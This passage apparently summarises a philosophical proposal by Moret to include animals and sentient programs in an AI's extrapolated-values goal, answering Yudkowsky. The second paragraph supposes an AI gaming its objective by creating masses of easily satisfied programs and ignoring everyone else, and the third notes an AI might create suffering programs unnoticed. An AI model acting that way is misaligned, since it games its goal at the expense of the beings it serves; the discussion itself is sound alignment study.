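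The same doubt applies to hens. Fred is recognisably the same man once he knows where the diamond is, but a hen that could follow moral arguments would be so unlike any real hen that her opinions might reveal little about what is good for hens. We have much better evidence that real hens want perches and nests, and an AI could count those wants without extrapolating them. This would answer much of Yudkowsky's second argument, and hens' protection would no longer depend entirely on whether people cared about them.

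Another problem is that an AI trying to satisfy as many wishes as possible could create huge numbers of programs with easily satisfied wishes, then ignore everyone else. Moret proposes that only existing beings should influence the decision to create new ones, and that new beings should count once they exist. This stops the AI from choosing whose wishes count, but existing beings could still try to create allies.

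Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to carry out the proposal. An AI designed to care about conscious programs might create vast numbers of them and fail to recognise that they were suffering. A programming error might make the AI pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wants. People who prefer a human-only version might react so strongly against including animals that animals end up worse off.
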